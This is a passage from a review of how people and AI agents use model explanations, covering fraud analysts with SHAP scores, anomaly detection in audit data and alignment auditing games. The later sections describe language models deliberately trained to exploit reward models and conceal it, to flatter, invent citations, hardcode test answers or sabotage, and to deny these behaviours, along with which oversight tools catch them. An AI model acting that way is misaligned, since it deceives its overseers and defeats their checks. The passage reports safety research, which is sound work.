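| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and random fields | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant fields | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

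In 2021, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In 2024, the score made them more accurate (p = 0.03) and faster. Adding explanations did not significantly change their accuracy or regret. SHAP slowed them down by 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by 14. But the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

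The analysts apparently recognized that the random and irrelevant fields were poor explanations, because they reported less confidence and rated the available information much lower. Yet their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

Some of the differences in time arise because Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each payment that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. Showing analysts the model's score reduced the share of referred payments from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. More referrals account for about six of SHAP's 16 extra seconds. The order of the explanations may also have mattered, because the analysts saw SHAP first and may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations later.

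### Which changes made the difference

The fraud rate alone can change which condition looks most accurate. In 2021, analysts with the data alone caught 36% of frauds and blocked 16% of legitimate payments. With explanations, they caught fewer frauds (26% to 31%) but also blocked fewer legitimate payments (10% to 13%). If 15% of the payments had been fraudulent and the analysts had made mistakes at the same rates, their accuracy would have been slightly higher with explanations (78% to 80%) than with the data alone (77%), instead of lower as it actually was.

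But the same calculation gives 72% for the score alone, so the fraud rate doesn't explain why the score went from harmful to helpful. The analysts behaved differently in the second study. With the score, they blocked more legitimate payments in 2021 (20%, up from 16%) but fewer in 2024 (12%, down from 19%). The option to refer payments may have helped, or the analysts may have become better at using the score. The 2021 result may also have been chance, since Jesus and colleagues used a lenient threshold for significance and the drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed too many things at once to separate these possibilities.

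The choice of measure explains why better accuracy in 2024 did not clearly save money. The score mainly reduced wrongly blocked payments, which cost less than missed frauds, and left the share of frauds caught almost unchanged at 49%.

The two studies' findings on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither study found that explanations clearly improved decisions, though with three analysts, neither could rule out a modest benefit.

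A larger follow-up, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases covered fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in the stand-in values they use for missing fields.

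No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios for a correct decision, compared with no explanation, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. The highest had a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, which includes no effect but leaves a useful gain possible. The odds ratios for confidence were all above 1, up to 1.58. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations could encourage over-reliance. Higher confidence without a reliable gain in accuracy supports that concern but doesn't directly measure over-reliance.

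Computed measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people found clear. The version that scored best on sparsity and one test of faithfulness was among those participants most often called confusing. Tests with people can also mislead. In a 2022 version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations would help people with a real task.

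### When nobody sees the prediction alone

The 2024 study would have seemed to support SHAP if it had left out the condition that showed only the score. The table compares SHAP's results with each of the two possible baselines.

| SHAP and score compared with | Accuracy | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 5.3 points higher | 11.9 seconds faster |
| Data and score | 0.3 points lower | 16.0 seconds slower |

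The first comparison counts the score's effect as part of the explanation's. It would suit a retailer deciding whether to buy the whole system, but only the second shows whether the explanation adds anything. Guo and colleagues' behavioural value uses the second kind of comparison for this reason.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which Lundberg and colleagues (2018) asked five anaesthetists to judge from records of past operations which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. They never saw the predictions without explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

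Leaving out a comparison group can also hide a benefit. In the 2021 figures, analysts with SHAP were 2.3 points less accurate than with the data alone, but 8.7 points more accurate than with the score alone. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' X-ray study compared the video only with heatmaps, so the radiologists could have preferred the video even if both kinds of explanation made their judgements worse.

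### Unusual entries in company accounts

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are free of serious errors and fraud. The accounts consist of journal entries, each of which records part of a transaction, with details such as the date, the amount and the employee who entered it. There are often too many to read, and few have a label saying whether they are correct. An autoencoder can help because it needs no labels. It learns the usual patterns, then flags an entry x if it cannot rebuild it accurately:

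‖x − D(E(x))‖² > δ

where δ is a threshold. A high error means that the entry is unusual, which is not the same as wrong.

The total error doesn't tell an auditor where to look. Sattarov, Herurkar and Hees (2022), in *Explaining Anomalies using Denoising Autoencoders for Financial Tabular Data*, therefore calculate a score for each field. They corrupt some of the fields at random during training and teach the autoencoder to restore the originals, so that it learns what a field should contain. The scores for a new record are

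π = 1 − a for a category, and π = 1 − e^(−(x − x̂)²) for a number

where a is the probability that the autoencoder gives to the category in the record, x is the number in the record after rescaling, and x̂ is the autoencoder's version of it. The score for the whole record is the sum.

Suppose an entry records travel expenses, by a particular employee, on a Sunday. The autoencoder gives these three values probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.02, so their scores are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.98. The rescaled amount is 1.5, which the autoencoder reconstructs as 1.0, for a score of 0.22. The total is 1.35, mostly because of the day. The autoencoder also produces a possible replacement, such as Monday. This is useful to Sattarov and colleagues' intended users, who check data that financial firms report to regulators and can ask a firm to confirm a particular field.

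The field with the highest score may not be the source of the problem. If someone entered the wrong employee's name, Sunday might get the highest score only because that employee never works on Sundays. To deal with this, a method called RESHAPE takes the fields with the highest errors and uses Shapley values to calculate how much every field in the entry contributed to each error. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) reports that RESHAPE's developers compared it with other uses of Shapley values on fidelity, stability and robustness. *Attributable Decomposition of Deep Learning Anomaly Detection in Financial Statements* (Tripathi, 2025) describes similar tests, including one with 300 artificial anomalies among 238,894 payments by a city government. Such tests can show whether a method finds the altered field, but not whether an auditor would decide correctly after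 seeing the result.

Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022), in *XAI in the Audit Domain*, consulted auditors. They used an autoencoder to label 6,643 entries from a food company's revenue account as normal or suspicious, and trained three simpler or more familiar models to predict those labels: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network explained with SHAP. Each produced a ranking of 19 fields by importance. The rankings were similar for most fields, but each had a different field at the top. The posting key, a code for the type of entry, ranked very high in two of them, while the decision tree did not use it. These rankings come from models that imitate the autoencoder, and their disagreements show that at least some of them describe the autoencoder imperfectly.

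Nine auditors, most with one to three years of experience, ranked the same fields by relevance and rated nine statements from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. They considered machine learning useful for auditing and explanations necessary. But they rated the statement that the models' rankings matched their experience only about 3 on average. They explained that the models relied on technical codes in which people struggle to see patterns, and said that this gave them new insights.

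Gnoss and colleagues conclude that explanations can capture what auditors know and also teach them something new. The low rating for agreement only weakly supports the first claim. The second may be true, but a ranking that surprises an auditor could either reveal a real pattern or be wrong. Tripathi goes further and cites the study as confirming that SHAP explanations are usable, but the auditors did not use them to decide whether any entry was wrong. A study could test this by giving auditors the same flagged entries with and without the explanations, then counting the real errors they found and the correct entries they wasted time on.

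## Auditors looking for hidden behaviour in language models

Before a company releases a language model, its reviewers have to judge the whole model, including any behaviours or goals that nobody has warned them about. In an ordinary audit, nobody can tell whether the reviewers missed something. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. This test is called an *auditing game*, and the altered model is called a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists use in experiments.

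### A model with a concealed objective

Several later studies build on an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model in the game exploits *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first trains on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and some are harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The model then learns to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it does.

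The chocolate is only a symptom. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model does whatever it believes a reward model will score highly, which is the common cause of the chocolate and the other symptoms.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different access played the auditing game without knowing the objective, and three found it. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

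That shows people can use sparse features in a successful audit, but not how much the features contributed. The game had only four teams and one model, and the teams also had other techniques. A feature can also lead an auditor in this game to the training documents that introduced the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

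### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from 2025, therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents that can start afresh each time. An agent that could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data won 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early idea. Running many of them in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick the right report.

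Interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. But the agents failed when the sparse autoencoder had been trained on text that didn't include the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in prose but often invent details, could work without those documents. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text only. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target model and, depending on the condition, use the NLA, the sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data.

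Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time, by Anthropic's figures. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In the terms that Guo and colleagues use for explanations, the NLA's behavioural value was between 9 and 15 percentage points. The results differed when agents could search the training data:

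| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, including the invented documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

Agents did better with data from only the first stage of training than with all the data. They tended to assume that the flaw came from later training, so they searched that data when they had it. When they had only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

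In a typical success with the NLA, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read a description of this behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause, but it did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but its features did not reveal the general idea of reward-model bias.

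Three of the researchers' choices limit how far the success rates generalise. They placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so it may have learned about the Oxford study from the same documents as that model, and not only from the activations. This is legitimate in an audit, but it makes the successes weaker evidence that the descriptions are faithful. Finally, the researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules missed valid successes. Two of them checked the new rules by hand against 22 reports, but the success rate still depends partly on the change.

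### When good evidence does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a broader test than one model with one flaw. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and others from example conversations. All then had further training, in a milder or stronger form, not to admit the behaviour.

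The auditor was again an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the success rates across all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
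| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The model's answer starts with chosen words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On average, the five tools that do use internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against admitting their hidden behaviour. On models with the stronger training, these five tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

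Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's conclusions. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it:

- **Agents neglected useful tools.** Agents that could give the model raw text to continue, without a helper, never did so in two thirds of runs.
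- **Noise distracted them.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those instead.
- **They could not turn evidence into a hypothesis.** One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

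Sparse features did help in one case. A model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and agents that could only talk to the model identified this in one of 16 runs. When they could also use features about AI governance and criticism of government to guide their questions, they identified it in eight. But agents succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that use a helper model, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose this case from among 56 models as an illustration.

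The gap is another reason not to judge a tool by a label score or by whether its output looks informative. But the agent may have caused part of the gap, since a stronger model or a person might have asked better follow-up questions about the programming features.

### Whether planted flaws are realistic

A planted flaw may be easier to read from a model's internals than a natural one. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. A natural mistake usually has its cause in the prompt itself, as when the names of a program's inputs mislead the model, so the concept behind it looks ordinary. This could explain why NLAs helped in the auditing game but not when Karvonen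 and colleagues asked AI predictors about natural behaviours.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way a flaw is planted in a model affects the success of auditing tools. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless flaws, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they tried to match how often the models showed the flaw. The tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. The tools were often less successful with flaws blended into a model's original training, a more realistic method, than with flaws added afterwards. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

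An auditor's success also depends on what the model writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases. For each model, a judge measured how often the written reasoning for its biased answers openly used the bias. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of auditors who did not use the model's internals. If a model usually states its bias, an auditor may find it just by reading the reasoning.

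### Sources of hypotheses

The main argument for readable features is that they can suggest ideas the auditor did not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that auditors of new models often start with only a vague idea of why a model behaved oddly. They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than the answer to a leading question. If a description mentions Russian before anyone has asked about it, the auditor's question cannot have prompted it. A false description does little harm when it is used only to suggest ideas, provided the auditor tests it before believing it.

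Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need the tools even for this. They took four odd behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, including the English message that received a Russian answer, and described each one without its cause. They then asked two older Claude models, ten times each per behaviour, for five possible causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

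This check is useful but slightly generous. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally picked out the relevant details. Somebody also had to notice the behaviour first. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools could still be valuable for scanning many transcripts or finding the planted flaw in a model organism.

Testing a guess can also be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues' program finds the cause of a behaviour by editing the prompt and running the model again, which costs about $2 per investigation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that current interpretability tools bring AI auditors no clear gains, but it relies on the same experiments, so it is not independent support. Editing the prompt is less helpful for finding out whether a model recognised a test without saying so, because the edit may also change what the model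 recognises.

### Simpler methods on a known rule

An auditing tool can appear useful just because it draws out information that a direct question would also have drawn out. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small language models. Each learned a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions from up to four of ten fields, much as the bank's model might block a payment if the payee is new and the sum is large. Some models also learned to explain the rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

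Let D be the example decisions that the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the output of the tool, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that an ideal auditor's gain in accuracy from the tool is at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has the rest, measured in natural-logarithm units. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If W only repeats what the model has already explained, the gain is zero.

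In the experiment, an AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and predicted the model's other decisions. The columns show the explanations the models had learned to give.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
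| Labelled sparse features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Best attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| None, but a simple program replaces the agent | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The model's own explanation was the best source when it was accurate, and attribution was the best source otherwise. Sparse features made almost no difference because they could not distinguish fields that mattered to the rule from fields that did not. For example, a "new payee" feature would be active for every new payee, whether or not the model used that fact in its decision.

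The last row shows a program that lists possible rules consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it came within about three points of the best attribution method. However, it had the advantage of being given the form of the rule by the researchers. The sparse autoencoders may also have lacked features for the new rules, because they came from an existing collection and were not trained on the altered models.

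### What is known about human auditors

Nearly all these results come from AI agents, so they don't give a success rate for people. They show either that a tool's output contains information at least one kind of reader can use, or that a particular agent failed to use it. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so it is hard to tell which tools would help human auditors. People might also do worse than agents, because they would tire of reading hundreds of feature labels or NLA descriptions.

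*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) adds some direct evidence to that from the original four teams. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But the saboteurs had not learned to conceal their sabotage, and the test does not show how the person would have done without the agent.

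*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) covers a smaller part of an auditor's job, finding the sparse features for a given concept. The system includes 26 layers of a small language model, with 16,384 features in each. A user types a concept, and the system compares it with the features' automatic labels, shows which layers have the closest matches, and draws the features as a map. The user can then test a feature on new text or steer the model with it.

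One display plots each example passage by how strongly it activates the feature and how closely it matches the label. If the label is good, the points lie near a diagonal line. In a demonstration, an expert found a passage that strongly activated a feature labelled as about plants but did not match the label. The passage used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature was responding partly to the word itself.

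Twelve computer science students with some experience of language model research tried the system. They spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their own. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, and all were willing to use the system again, which suggests that it is pleasant to use. But Li and colleagues report ratings and interviews, not how often the students chose a suitable feature, so the students could have been pleased with a wrong answer, as with DINOv2's features. The study also had no comparison group doing the task with an ordinary search.

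No controlled trial of these auditing tools with people seems to have appeared by December 2026. A good one would randomly assign auditors to at least three groups, all able to talk to the model and given the same other tools and amount of time. One group would also get the feature descriptions, another would get descriptions from a different model, and a third would get none. Comparing the first two groups would show whether any benefit depends on the descriptions' content. Auditors would write down their hypotheses before testing them, so that the researchers could tell whether the descriptions suggested the right idea or only made people more confident in it.

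Tests of auditors should include some models with no planted flaw. Every AuditBench model has one, and the agents could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a company would have to investigate each wrong guess. The flaws should also come from several training methods, and the graders should not know which tools an auditor had.

Such a trial would need about 170 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 35% to 50% at the usual threshold for significance. With three groups and four audits per person, that is about 130 people, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors. A shorter, more practical task could have people read a fixed set of conversations and descriptions from one model and name the model's flaw, though this would leave out the follow-up questions that AuditBench's agents often got wrong.
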